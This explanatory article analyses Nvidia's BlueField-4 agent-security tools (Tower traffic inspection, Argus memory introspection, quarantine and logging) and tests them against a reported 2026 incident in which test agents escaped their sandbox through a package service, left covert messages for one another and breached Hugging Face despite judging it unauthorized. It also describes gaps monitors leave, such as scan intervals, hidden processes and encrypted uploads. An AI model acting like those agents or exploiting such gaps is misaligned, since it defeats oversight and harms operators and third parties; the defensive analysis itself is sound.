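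DOCA Vault narrows the gap for files. It lets the card present network storage to the host as if it were a local drive. When a program tries to open, read or write a file there, the card can check which program made the request before allowing access. Nvidia lists Vault as part of the DOCA security software, but not specifically as part of Sentry. The independent note *Vera BlueField-4 STX* points out that Vault works only with files and does not support S3, a common way of storing data in the cloud. S3 requests normally travel as web traffic, so Tower may be able to check those instead.

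### What the text leaves out

Even a complete record of an agent's messages may not show why it did something. One of the five principles in Nvidia's launch post is to scale an agent's authority with "reasoning visibility", which seems to mean that an operator should give an agent more freedom only if its reasoning can be inspected. Tower can help with that inspection when a company runs its own model and the model's full reasoning passes through the card.

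Many companies use outside models, however, and some providers return only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. Decrypting the connection cannot recover text the provider never sent. A model may also reach an answer without writing out its reasoning, which leaves no reasoning for Tower to read. In the earlier example, the invoice agent's reasoning might have revealed whether it opened the employment contracts to check a payment or to look for something to leak. Without that reasoning, a classifier has to judge the agent mostly by which files it opened and what it did next.

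Fixed rules are much less affected because they do not depend on the agent's motives. A rule against issuing refunds works whether the agent has misunderstood its task or is following a malicious instruction. The operator can rely on the rules for the most serious actions and use the classifiers to look for warning signs.

An agent can also make its messages hard to read. If it encrypted a customer list before uploading it, Tower would remove the TLS encryption and find only scrambled data. A rule could block any upload that Tower cannot interpret, but it would also block some legitimate backups and compressed files.

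### The privacy cost

To check the contents of requests, Tower must be able to read whatever the agent sends. That includes customers' names and payments for the invoice agent, and could include patient records or confidential legal advice for an agent in a hospital or law firm. Nvidia says that Argus, Sentry's memory reader, protects privacy by extracting only operational and security information, not personally identifiable information. That claim does not cover Tower, which could hardly inspect an agent's conversations without reading personal details in them.

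The readable text makes the card a more valuable target. An intruder who took over the card could collect the conversations of every agent behind it, along with any access keys in their requests. Logs add to the risk because they can keep the same information for months. A log that records only the rule, the destination and the decision is safer than one with the full text, but it gives investigators much less information after a breach. Operators could keep full text only for the requests that Tower refuses or a classifier flags.

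Nvidia designed the BlueField cards in rented servers for the cloud company to control, and the customer has no access to their management functions. If the cloud company also ran Tower and held the certificates, it could read its customers' prompts and data, which TLS would normally keep private as they crossed its network. A customer could refuse to trust the cloud company's certificate authority, but then Tower couldn't read the customer's traffic. Before trusting it, the customer would want to know who can read the decrypted text, how long the cloud company keeps it, and whether particularly sensitive services can be exempt.

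## How Sentry reads the host's memory

DOCA Tower can read a request from the invoice agent, but the text does not show whether the request came from the harness the company installed or from an altered copy. DOCA Argus provides evidence of the source by using the host's memory to identify the programs, containers and connections on the host. Security researchers call this memory introspection. Copilot, a 2004 research monitor, used a plug-in card to check a server's kernel in a similar way.

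### Reading memory without the processor

A network card needs access to the host's memory to send and receive data. It writes incoming data straight into memory and fetches outgoing data from there. This is called direct memory access (DMA), and it saves the processor from copying every byte.

Argus uses DMA to read memory unrelated to network traffic. The card sends a memory address over PCIe, the high-speed link between a processor and its cards, and the memory hardware returns the bytes at that address. This involves no program on the host, so an intruder cannot prevent the read by shutting down a security program.

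But another piece of hardware in the host, the IOMMU, can restrict which memory addresses a card may reach. Operating systems use it because a faulty or malicious card could otherwise read passwords from memory. Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* tells operators to put the IOMMU in passthrough mode, which generally removes these restrictions, and then restart the host. Nvidia's software catalogue says that Argus needs no host configuration, which can only be true if this mode is already on.

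The host's kernel controls the IOMMU, so an intruder who took over the kernel might be able to block Argus's reads or redirect them to harmless-looking memory. Nvidia's guide does not discuss this attack. The intruder could not alter Argus itself, because it runs on the card, which is separate from the host.

### From bytes to processes

Raw memory is a long row of numbers without labels. The same eight bytes could be part of a photo, a password or the address of another record. The kernel can interpret them because its code contains the layout of its records, but the card starts without that layout. The difference between the bytes and their meaning is called the semantic gap.

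Linux keeps a record for every process, or running program, with the process's number and name and the addresses of related records. The position of each item in the record varies between kernel versions. If the name starts 1,800 bytes into the record in one version and 1,816 bytes in the next, a monitor that used the old position would read whatever Linux now stores just before the name.

Based on Nvidia's guide, WWT's technical account and the way Linux organises its records, Argus works roughly like this:

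1. It identifies the version of the Linux kernel on the host.
2. It loads a memory map for that version, with the locations of the main records and the position of each item in them.
3. It finds one process record and reads the number, name and other details.
4. It follows the addresses in that record to the process's open files and network connections, and to the data that links the process to a container.
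5. It moves on to the next process record and continues until it has covered them all.
6. It compares the results with its rules and reports anything relevant.

The addresses in these records are virtual, so Argus also has to translate each one into a physical location using the kernel's tables. An early version could handle only four-level tables, a common form, and only on x86 processors, according to Nvidia's *DOCA SDK Documentation*. That version could not have monitored a Vera CPU, which is an Arm processor. The current guide lists both x86 and Arm.

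Argus normally generates the memory map itself. If that fails, an administrator can install debugging files on the host, build the map there and copy it to the card. Building the map on a clean machine with the same kernel would be safer, because an intruder who controlled the host could supply a false one. If no map fits, Argus shows "No Matching Profile Found" and cannot interpret the memory. Operators should therefore test each kernel update with Argus before installing it widely.

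An intruder who controls the kernel could also falsify the records without changing the map, for instance by removing a malicious process from the list. Argus has a high-severity alert for hidden processes. Nvidia does not explain how Argus detects them, but a common method is to compare several kernel records, since a process removed from one list usually has to remain on another to keep running.

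### What happens between scans

Argus scans the memory repeatedly, and the operator can set the delay between scans in minutes, seconds or milliseconds. Each scan is a snapshot, so Argus can miss a program that starts and finishes between two scans. If Argus took an instantaneous snapshot every 150 milliseconds, it would have about a 7% chance of catching a program that ran for 10 milliseconds. Many of an agent's commands, such as listing a folder, take about that long.

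Argus can recover some of these commands from the history kept by Bash, a widely used shell (a program that runs typed commands). But harnesses often start Bash in a mode that keeps no history, and according to the guide, Argus supports no other shell. Argus also has configurable limits on how many processes, threads and open files it tracks. An agent could exceed the process limit by starting thousands of processes, though Argus would report that the limit had been reached.

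### The five kinds of check

Most of Argus's checks rely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. Argus mainly uses SHA-256, a standard method, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

| Check | What it means | What it could reveal about the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
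| Container hash | Identifies the image, or packaged set of files, from which a container started | Somebody started the agent from an unofficial image |
| Process integrity | Compares running programs and their libraries with the originals in the image | A doctored library is copying the agent's access keys |
| Unexpected shell | Looks for Bash commands, erased command history and reverse shells, which let someone elsewhere type commands into the machine | An intruder is controlling the container from another country |
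| Unexpected connection | Records which process opened a network connection, and flags unusually long or large ones | A file-compression program is uploading data |
| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | Compares programs and libraries with a list of approved components | The agent has installed a tool that nobody approved |

An SBOM usually lists the names and versions of a program's components. For Argus, the operator provides the hashes of approved programs and libraries. A container hash identifies only the image a container started from, so it doesn't reflect later changes. A container with an approved image hash could still be running a malicious program that an intruder added after it started.

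Nvidia's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* describes a sample program that uses the card's memory-reading library to run a stricter integrity check. The program hashes the parts of a process's memory that should never change, then rechecks them at regular intervals. This can reveal code that an intruder altered in memory without changing the file on disk. The Argus guide does not list this exact check, but Argus raises an alert when a process makes a region of its memory executable, a common step in running injected code.

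These checks work best when software is predictable. According to Nvidia's guide, containers from the same image should behave alike, so a deviation may be a sign of an attack. In its April 2025 launch post, Nvidia said it had built Argus for containers such as its NIM microservices, which are packaged AI models. A container that only serves a model should run the same few programs every day, but a coding agent may write, compile and run a new program every few minutes, and each one could set off the "Foreign Binary Executed" alert. Some harnesses also run on JavaScript engines that normally create executable memory. Nvidia wrote of "eliminating false positives" in the launch post, but it does not appear to have published a false-alarm rate for agents.

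The integrity alerts in Nvidia's guide could also miss an attack on the harness, because they cover compiled programs and libraries. Developers write many harnesses in Python or JavaScript, so the program the kernel runs is the language's interpreter. If an intruder edited the harness's Python script, the interpreter's hash would stay the same. Argus can report that a process has written to a file and can calculate the file's new hash, but the operator would need a rule that treats a change to this script as serious. It would be simpler to make the harness's files read-only and put the agent's own programs in a separate container with looser rules.

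### Two identical requests

According to Nvidia's October post, Sentry combines network traffic with evidence about container hashes, process integrity and approved SBOMs. Suppose the company runs two copies of the invoice agent from the same approved image. An intruder has replaced a library in one container with a version that stores a copy of every invoice. Both agents then request invoice 1042 from the billing server, using the same method, path and credentials.

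Tower cannot distinguish the requests by their contents. But each arrives over a network connection with its own address and port number, and Argus records these details along with the process and container that opened the connection. Sentry can probably use them to match each request to its source. The operator could then add a condition to Tower's rules:

```
allow if the request matches the invoice rules
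     and the container's image is approved
     and every program and library running in it is approved
```

| Evidence | Unmodified container | Altered container |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | GET /invoices/1042 | GET /invoices/1042 |
| Image hash | Approved | Approved |
| Main program | Matches the original | Matches the original |
| Libraries | All approved | One not approved |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

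If the altered container sent its request before Argus had scanned the new library, Tower would have no reason to refuse it. An operator could require a completed scan before a new process may send anything, which would add a short delay. Tower should also refuse requests when memory evidence is missing, or an intruder could bypass the check by interfering with Argus.

OpenShell complicates the matching because its supervisor relays the agent's requests, so the connection that reaches the card may belong to the supervisor. Sentry would then have to trace the request back to the agent through a second connection inside the host.

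According to Nvidia's mid-2026 post, DOCA Vault, which controls access to files on network storage, uses the same evidence to identify the program behind each request. WWT says Argus can also collect details of InfiniBand traffic from the kernel's records, which partly fills a gap in Tower's coverage.

Memory evidence is also useful after an incident, because an agent may misreport what it did, as in some of the breakouts Nvidia described. If the invoice agent claimed to have opened only billing files, an investigator could check that against Argus's list of the files its processes had opened. The records need careful handling because they include Bash commands and the options used to start programs. Both can contain customers' names or passwords, although Nvidia says Argus does not expose personal information.

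### Up to 1,000 times faster than what?

Nvidia says that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than other "agentless" tools, which work without running a security program on the machine they protect. "Agent" here refers to that program, not to an AI agent.

The description of the rival tools has changed slightly. In April 2025, Nvidia compared Argus with "existing agentless solutions". GamesBeat's report on the storage version of the BlueField-4 used the phrase "existing agentless runtime solutions", and Nvidia's mid-2026 post referred to "software-only agentless approaches". None of the three sources names a rival product, describes a test or gives a detection time in seconds. Nvidia does not appear to have published the baseline for its comparison anywhere else.

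Without a baseline, the figure doesn't show how fast Argus is. Some agentless tools copy a server's disk once a day and search the copy for problems. A tool 1,000 times faster than a daily scan would take about 86 seconds. If the other tool took an hour, Argus would take 3.6 seconds, and if it took ten seconds, Argus would take a hundredth of a second. Only the last would give Sentry much chance of stopping a fast attack.

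The comparison also leaves out ordinary security agents, which may well be faster than Argus on a healthy machine because the kernel notifies them directly as soon as a program starts. The figure has stayed at 1,000 since Argus ran on older cards, although the BlueField-4 is much more powerful, which suggests that it does not come from a new test of Sentry. A buyer could get a more useful number by starting a harmless reverse shell and timing how long the alert takes.

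### The claim of no overhead

Nvidia called Argus a "zero-overhead" design in April 2025 and said it does not affect system performance. WWT reasons that the security software takes no time from the host's processors because it runs on the card's own. Neither company published measurements to support the claim.

The reasoning is sound for processor time, but each read still uses some of the host's memory bandwidth and PCIe bandwidth. The amounts are probably tiny. If Argus read a gigabyte every second, it would use less than 0.1% of the 1.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth that Nvidia lists for a Vera CPU, and less than 1% of the card's PCIe bandwidth. In its documentation for App Shield, the card's memory-reading library, Nvidia more cautiously calls the method "least disruptive" to programs on the host.

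Argus is more likely to slow work on the card, where it shares processors and memory with Tower. If an operator shortened the delay between scans to catch brief commands, Tower might have less computing power for checking messages. Nvidia has not published figures for the two running together.

### The conflict with confidential computing

Argus needs to read the host's memory, but confidential computing is designed to stop outsiders from reading it. A hospital might want to run an agent on patient records in a rented data centre without letting the cloud company see them. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of the hospital's virtual machine and controls access to it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the design treats the cloud company's administrators, its virtual-machine software and attached devices as untrusted. A BlueField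 card is an attached device, so it would get scrambled data or an error if it read the protected memory without permission.

Vera CPUs support this kind of protection. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* reports that they include Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which their predecessor, Grace, lacked. Arm (2023) calls the architecture's protected environments Realms. Nvidia told reporters that the feature allows the first "rack-scale" trusted execution environment, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

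Nvidia does not appear to have said whether Argus can monitor programs inside a Realm. Its Vera specifications list the BlueField-4 and confidential computing, and Nvidia's post on its HPE systems promotes confidential computing and runtime threat detection for the same product family. Neither source explains how the two would work together on the same agent. The Argus guide does not mention confidential computing.

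They could in principle be made compatible. Tom's Hardware says that Vera supports device assignment, which can give a protected virtual machine a device of its own. The hospital might verify the card's software through attestation and then let the card read the Realm's memory. But the cloud company normally controls the card, so the hospital would need to be sure the company couldn't use it to read patient records. The hospital's virtual machine would also have to grant the access, so an agent that took over the machine might be able to withdraw it.

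Without such an arrangement, Sentry could still use Tower to check traffic leaving the Realm, if the hospital let it decrypt the messages. Attestation could show which software the Realm started with, but it would not normally reveal a program an intruder added later. Moving the memory checks inside the Realm would help, but then they would no longer be out-of-band.

The conflict matters less for a company that runs its own agents on its own servers, since it has little reason to hide their memory from its own card. The conflict is hardest to avoid for customers who rent servers and have valuable data, and Nvidia recommends both kinds of protection to them.

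### Harm from an unmodified program

Even a perfect view of memory would not show what an agent is trying to achieve. In the earlier example, a customer's email tricks the invoice agent into issuing a refund. The container started from the approved image, every library matches the SBOM, and the harness sends the refund request as its developers intended. The malicious instruction is ordinary text in the agent's conversation, so it does not change any program's hash. The model that followed the instruction runs on other machines, outside the host's memory.

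An agent can do a lot of damage using only approved programs. A Python interpreter can search a network, copy files or attack another server, depending on the script it runs. Argus may flag unusual options or connections, but many agents need to run new scripts and contact new systems to do their jobs.

The conversation is in the harness's memory, so a card could in theory read it there. But WWT describes Argus as interpreting the kernel's records, which have a known layout for each kernel version. Every harness stores its conversations differently, and Tower can read most of that text as it crosses the network. Tower's rules and classifiers are therefore the main way to judge whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Argus can supply them with the identity of the program making a request, but an approved program may still make a harmful request.

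## How Sentry stops an agent, tested on the Hugging Face breach

When Tower or Argus finds a violation, Sentry can refuse a single request or quarantine the agent by cutting it off from models, tools and networks. A refusal is enough if the invoice agent has only asked for a folder it isn't allowed to read. Quarantine is for when the operator no longer trusts the agent's next request either, for example because an unapproved program is running in its container.

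### What quarantine cuts off

The card can quarantine an agent without relying on the host, because the agent's traffic has to pass through the card. If the invoice agent began uploading customer records, the card could drop the agent's requests to the model, its calls to the billing server and any other connection it tried to open.

Losing access to the model does the most to stop the agent. The harness needs the model's reply before each new step, so under quarantine it would wait until the request timed out, then retry or stop with an error. It could not plan a way around the block, because the model does the planning and is on the other side of the card.

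Programs that the agent has already started can keep running, however. If the harness had just launched a script to delete the billing folder, cutting the network would not save the files. A script could also wait a day and try to reconnect. The agent might even have downloaded a small language model to the host in advance, though it would probably plan much worse with that than with a model running on a rack of GPUs. Stopping local programs requires action on the host itself. OpenShell's gateway can remove the sandbox, but if an intruder controls the host's kernel, the safest course is to shut the machine down and rebuild it. The card cannot stop programs that the agent has planted on other machines, although they too lose the model's guidance if it came through the card.

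Many agents can share one card, so the operator also has to decide whether to block one agent's connections or the whole host's. Blocking one agent leaves the others working, but it may not be enough if an intruder has taken over the kernel, because the intruder could send traffic from another agent's address. Blocking the whole host would be safer but would interrupt every job on it.

TrendAI, which sells a security product that runs on BlueField cards, lists milder responses: blocking a single file, quarantining a workload's data, and a read-only mode for activity that is "suspicious but not confirmed". In read-only mode, the invoice agent could keep looking for the billing error but could not issue a refund. Read-only mode does little against theft, since a thief only needs to read the data and get a copy out.

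### Records that reveal tampering

Nvidia says Sentry keeps "attested telemetry and tamper-evident records" on the BlueField-4. Tamper-evident means that someone might still change a record, but an investigator would notice.

A common way to do this is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before. Suppose record 501 lists a refund request by the invoice agent. If an intruder changed "refund" to "read", the record's hash would change and no longer match the copy in record 502. The intruder could recalculate the hashes in every later record, but the forgery would still be detectable if the card had already sent a recent hash to another machine. Sentry may use this method or a similar one.

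A hash chain protects records only after the card has written them. A modified version of Sentry could write false records and still link them in a valid hash chain. Attestation addresses this by showing which software the card was running when it wrote the records.

The card gives investigators a second record of events, in addition to the host's own log. According to Nvidia, the card's monitoring and telemetry continue even if an intruder takes over the host. Comparing the two records could show when the host's log became inaccurate. The card's records could also show which services the agent contacted, and therefore which passwords the company needs to change.

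These benefits depend on settings. According to Nvidia's guide to an earlier version of Argus, the software saves its log on the card, starts a new file when the current one reaches a set size, and keeps a limited number of old files. By default, it does not send the records to another system. If the operator left that setting unchanged, an agent could generate enough activity to make Argus delete the earliest evidence, without breaking into the card.

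The same guide separates events, such as a new process, from alerts, which indicate an immediate threat. Exporting only the alerts could save storage, but an investigator would usually need the events as well, because the early steps of an attack often look harmless when they happen.

### How much can happen in a few milliseconds

Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice-president of enterprise AI, says Sentry "can quarantine a suspicious agent in milliseconds" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry*, 2026). Nvidia's October post on OpenShell says that Sentry can quarantine agents within milliseconds "when policy violations are detected", so the figure may exclude the time it takes to detect them.

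As an example with invented figures, suppose Argus scans the host's memory every 10 milliseconds, Sentry takes 5 milliseconds to analyse the result, and the card takes 1 millisecond to block the agent. A malicious program could start at any point between two scans, so it would run for 5 milliseconds on average before the next scan, and 10 at most. Analysis and blocking add 6 milliseconds, so the agent would be blocked 11 milliseconds after the program starts on average, and 16 at most.

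A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 2 megabytes in 16 milliseconds. An access key is often about 40 characters long, so 2 megabytes could hold 50,000 of them. Longer gaps between scans make the loss much larger:

| Delay between scans | Average time to block | Worst case | Data sent at 1 Gb/s in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 ms | 11 ms | 16 ms | 2 MB |
| 100 ms | 56 ms | 106 ms | 13 MB |
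| 1 second | 506 ms | 1,006 ms | 126 MB |

The example also assumes that each scan is instantaneous and catches the program. On a busy host with thousands of processes, reading all the relevant memory would take time.

An inline refusal avoids the problem, because no stolen keys leave while Tower is checking the request, however long that takes. But it only works if Tower recognises the request as forbidden. Quarantine is still useful after a refusal, because the agent might try another route. It is also the main defence when the evidence only appears after a request has gone through.

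### Nearly a thousand false alarms a day

Automatic quarantine also needs a very low rate of false alarms. Nvidia's figure of over 11,000 agent environments per rack comes from a measurement by the cloud company CoreWeave. If each environment sent one request per second, the rack would send about 950 million requests a day:

```
11,000 environments × 86,400 seconds = 950,400,000 requests
950,400,000 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 950 false alarms
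```

So even if Sentry wrongly flagged only one request in a million, the rack would have about 950 false alarms a day, or one per environment roughly every 12 days. One request per second is a lot for an agent that has to wait for a model's replies, but at one every ten seconds the rack would still have about 95 false alarms a day.

If every alarm led to quarantine, the rack would interrupt 950 legitimate jobs a day, some of them halfway through changing a database. An outsider who worked out which phrases set off the classifier could also take the invoice agent offline by putting them in an email.

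Having people check each alarm first takes a lot of staff time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a compromise the company adopted after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a single rack raised 950 false alarms a day and staff spent the full 30 minutes on each, the checks would take 475 hours a day, or about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If the rack also had one real attack a day, 950 of every 951 alarms would be false, and staff would soon expect every alarm to be false.

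Sentry could reduce false alarms by requiring evidence from both Tower and Argus before it quarantines an agent. If each wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless requests and their errors were independent, both would flag the same harmless request only once in a million. But requiring both would miss attacks that only one of them can detect, such as the email that tricks an unmodified invoice agent into issuing a refund. It would probably be better for Sentry to automatically quarantine any agent that breaks a fixed rule an innocent agent would have no reason to break, and to use milder responses when only a classifier flags the agent.

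### The July 2026 breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. A malicious dataset had run code on one of the machines that process uploads. The attacker then gained wider control of the machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent system used.

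Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the breach during a test on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left out the safeguards it uses for customers.

The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access. The agents could only install software packages through Artifactory, a service that fetches packages from outside and stores copies. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they broke in to look.

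OpenAI's longer account, published on 26 August, shows that the trouble began two months before the break-in:

1. **12 May:** during a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. The service gradually became a message board.
2. **26 May:** an agent reached the internet by making the package service send a request on its behalf.
3. **4 to 8 July:** the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, but the agents soon recreated the board and regained internet access.
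4. **9 and 10 July:** agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet.
5. **11 to 13 July:** agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its clusters.
6. **13 to 19 July:** agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

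Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. One agent can perform thousands of actions, so this is not the number of agents. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives a later count of 17,600 actions, most of which failed. According to The Decoder, they took place over two and a half days, which works out at about one every 12 seconds.

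At that pace, a quarantine within milliseconds would have been more than fast enough, and even a 30-minute delay would have allowed only about 150 more actions. Noticing the problem took far longer, as OpenAI's alert came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet.

A reliable record of outgoing traffic might have helped OpenAI trace the breach sooner. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI could have checked the record to see whether any of its servers had contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link the breach to its own systems until 20 July. The search could still have missed some connections, because the agents relayed some traffic through an account on another service, and a card at OpenAI would have recorded the relay's address instead of Hugging Face's.

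A detailed record can speed up an investigation. In its own investigation, Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the log, and within hours it had reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated the real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this work would usually take days.

### What Nvidia claims

At a briefing for the September launch, Boitano said that Nvidia's platform "could have stopped the breach" if the leading AI labs had adopted it early to test their models (Nellis, 2026). *Nvidia releases AI safety software*, the Reuters report that quotes him, opens with the stronger claim that the tools "would have stopped" the attack.

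Boitano's claim begins "From what we know" and applies only if labs had adopted the platform early. It covers OpenShell and Sentry together and does not establish that Sentry was necessary. The Straits Times also reports that Boitano did not comment on whether OpenAI or Anthropic plans to monitor training runs with the system.

Neither news report mentions a test, and Nvidia does not appear to have published one. A convincing test would repeat the ExploitGym evaluation with OpenShell and Sentry in place, in a copy of OpenAI's network with the same unknown flaws. The people writing the rules should not have read about the breach, because a rule against a known attack is easy to write.

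Nvidia also has a financial interest in the breach. Earlier in September, it agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, so it was selling Sentry as a remedy for a breach at a company it was about to own. The purchase might make it easier to test Sentry properly, since Hugging Face has the attack log.

Outside investigators have concentrated on the models' behaviour rather than Nvidia's platform. The Decoder reported that METR, an independent AI evaluator, wanted independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated the alignment problems behind the breach and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's August account.

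### The breach, stage by stage

For most stages of the attack, we can identify a rule that would have blocked the agents' requests, but OpenAI might not have written it in advance.

| Stage | A rule that could have stopped it | Would someone have written it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving messages in the package service | Agents may download packages but not write anything | Plausibly, though it would not catch every message |
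| Reaching the internet through the package service | The service may contact only approved package sites | Plausibly, but it has to apply to the service, not just to the agents |
| Contacting Modal and Hugging Face | Test agents may not contact outside sites | Yes, OpenAI already intended this |
| Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters | Machines that process uploads may not contact other internal systems | Only Hugging Face could have applied it |
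| Entering OpenAI's research cluster | Test agents may not contact the cluster's control systems | Probably, if someone had listed every route to them |

By default, OpenShell blocks every destination that its policy doesn't list. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to ensure no AI agent data leaves* (2026) promotes this as a safeguard against leaks, but it is of limited help here. OpenAI's sandboxes already had no direct internet access, and the agents got out through a service they had permission to use. An OpenShell policy would have had to list the same service for the agents to install any packages.

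A more detailed policy could have limited what the agents did there. After the rebuild, the agents spelled out messages by creating folders, and a download-only rule would have blocked the requests that created them. But OpenAI also found messages in the web addresses of requests, and an agent can put text in an address while appearing only to read. Blocking those messages would require an exact list of permitted packages, which is hard to write when nobody knows which packages a task will need.

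Sentry might not have blocked the agent's internet access, because the forbidden connection came from the package service's server. A card in the agent's own server would have detected only a request to an approved service. Sentry could have refused the forbidden connection only if the package server also had a card. In Nvidia's October design, Sentry monitors the servers where agents run, and an operator might not count the package server as one of them.

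An ordinary firewall in front of the package server could have enforced the same limit. A card would have a clear advantage only over a firewall running on the server itself. Agents gained administrator rights over the package service in June, and if they had also taken control of the server's operating system, they could have switched off a software firewall there more easily than they could have changed the card's rules.

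The agents' first step at Hugging Face was to upload a dataset, which looked like ordinary use of the site. If Hugging Face had used Sentry, Argus might have noticed an unfamiliar program or an unexpected connection on the machine that processed the upload. The agents' later movement between clusters would have been easier to forbid, since a machine that processes datasets should need to contact very few others. However, Boitano's claim was about using the platform at AI labs.

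### When hacking is the assigned job

Sentry's classifiers check for drift from an agent's assigned job, but here the assigned job was hacking. An attack on the test program and an attack on the package service can look much the same, and only the target shows which one the operator authorised. A classifier that flagged all hacking would have stopped the evaluation within minutes, and OpenAI's staff would probably have turned it off.

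Repeated failure would not have been a clear warning either. Most of the actions against Hugging Face failed, which would be suspicious in an invoice agent. But ExploitGym is extremely difficult. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, so an agent doing what the test required could try hundreds of approaches and fail.

Some of the agents' caution could also have misled a watchdog. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the action. A classifier looking for damage might have rated these requests harmless, although they could have shown the agent what it was able to destroy.

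Nvidia says its tools can also detect groups of agents. Ali Golshan, its senior director of AI software, told reporters that the tools use mathematical formulas to recognise workarounds, such as an agent that starts several sub-agents to avoid a block. But many of the agents in the breach belonged to separate test runs and made contact through the message board, so tracing which agent had started which might not have connected them. A monitor would have had to compare the traffic of many runs and detect that the agents were leaving text for one another.

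The agents' written reasoning was much more revealing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against reaching a solution. OpenAI runs its own models, so if their full reasoning passed between the GPUs and the harness, Tower could have read it. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is better evidence than Nvidia has offered, although OpenAI may have improved the system using what it learned from the breach.

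The breach is stronger evidence for monitoring in general than for a separate chip. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind but did not run them on these evaluations, so the agents did not have to disable them. Simpler measures might also have helped. In later tests, using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

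A lab that left its software monitors off might also have left Sentry off, or set it only to keep records. But a data-centre team could turn on Sentry for every server at once, so that researchers would have to ask for an exception. This would make it harder to leave out a whole class of evaluations by accident.

Automatic quarantine could also have made up for poor communication. An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp their significance. A rule that cut off any test agent with internet access would not have required anyone to understand the wider pattern, but it would have helped only if staff investigated before restarting the evaluations. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it removed exposed credentials, tightened access and resumed the evaluations, and the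 agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

The case for separate hardware is strongest at the end of the attack. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. That access might have let them stop or alter monitoring software running in the cluster. A monitor on the BlueField cards would have been much harder to reach and could still have cut the agents off from the model.

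## Copilot: a 2004 card that checked a server's kernel

In 2004, a team at the University of Maryland built Copilot, an early add-in card for checking servers that an intruder might have taken over. Like DOCA Argus, it had its own processor and read the host's memory without the kernel's help. It is unrelated to Microsoft's AI assistant of the same name.

Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) built Copilot to detect rootkits. A rootkit is a set of programs that an intruder installs after gaining administrator rights, mainly to stay hidden. The most sophisticated ones alter the kernel. If an administrator then asks for a list of running programs, the kernel leaves out the intruder's, and any security software on the same machine gets the same false list.

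A 2002 proposal had the same aim, but its designers tested it as a module inside the kernel it was supposed to check. The Maryland team got the idea working on a real card. The US Air Force provided part of the team's funding. Anderson had warned the Air Force in 1972 about hostile users modifying operating systems.

### How the card worked

In the test setup, the host was a desktop PC running as a server. The monitor was a small Intel computer on a card, plugged into the host's PCI bus (the predecessor of PCIe). The card sent its reports to an administrator's laptop.

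1. While the team believed the host was clean, the card read the kernel's code, the code of any loaded modules such as drivers, and the system call table. It calculated a hash of each.
2. Every 30 seconds, the card read the same memory and calculated the hashes again.
3. If a hash had changed, the card sent a report to the laptop.
4. A person decided whether an intruder or a legitimate administrator had made the change.

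The system call table lists the addresses of the kernel's code for basic operations, such as opening a file. If an intruder replaces one of these addresses, the kernel runs the intruder's code whenever a program requests that operation. The card checked places where a rootkit might direct the kernel to its code, because the team reasoned that hidden code does no harm until the kernel runs it. The team would have preferred to search for the malicious code itself, but PC processors of the time did not mark which parts of memory held code and which held data.

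Like Argus, the card had to convert the kernel's virtual addresses into physical ones. On the 32-bit PCs in the experiment, one subtraction was enough for most of the kernel:

```
physical address = virtual address − 0xc0000000
example: 0xc0300000 − 0xc0000000 = 0x00300000
```

For modules, which Linux stored in scattered pieces, the card had to read the kernel's own address tables and look up each piece.

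The card sent its reports to the laptop over a separate cable. The team considered sending encrypted reports through the host, which would have allowed a cheaper card, but the host would have needed extra software and an intruder could have blocked the reports. The laptop also contacted the card regularly so it could alert the administrator if the card stopped responding, for example because an intruder had switched off the host. Sentry's operators would be wise to treat missing reports as an alarm too.

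### Twelve rootkits and a busy web server

The team installed 12 publicly available Linux rootkits on the host, and Copilot detected each one within 30 seconds. Six of the rootkits were complete enough for a real attacker to use. The other six each demonstrated a single function, such as hiding a program or recording keystrokes.

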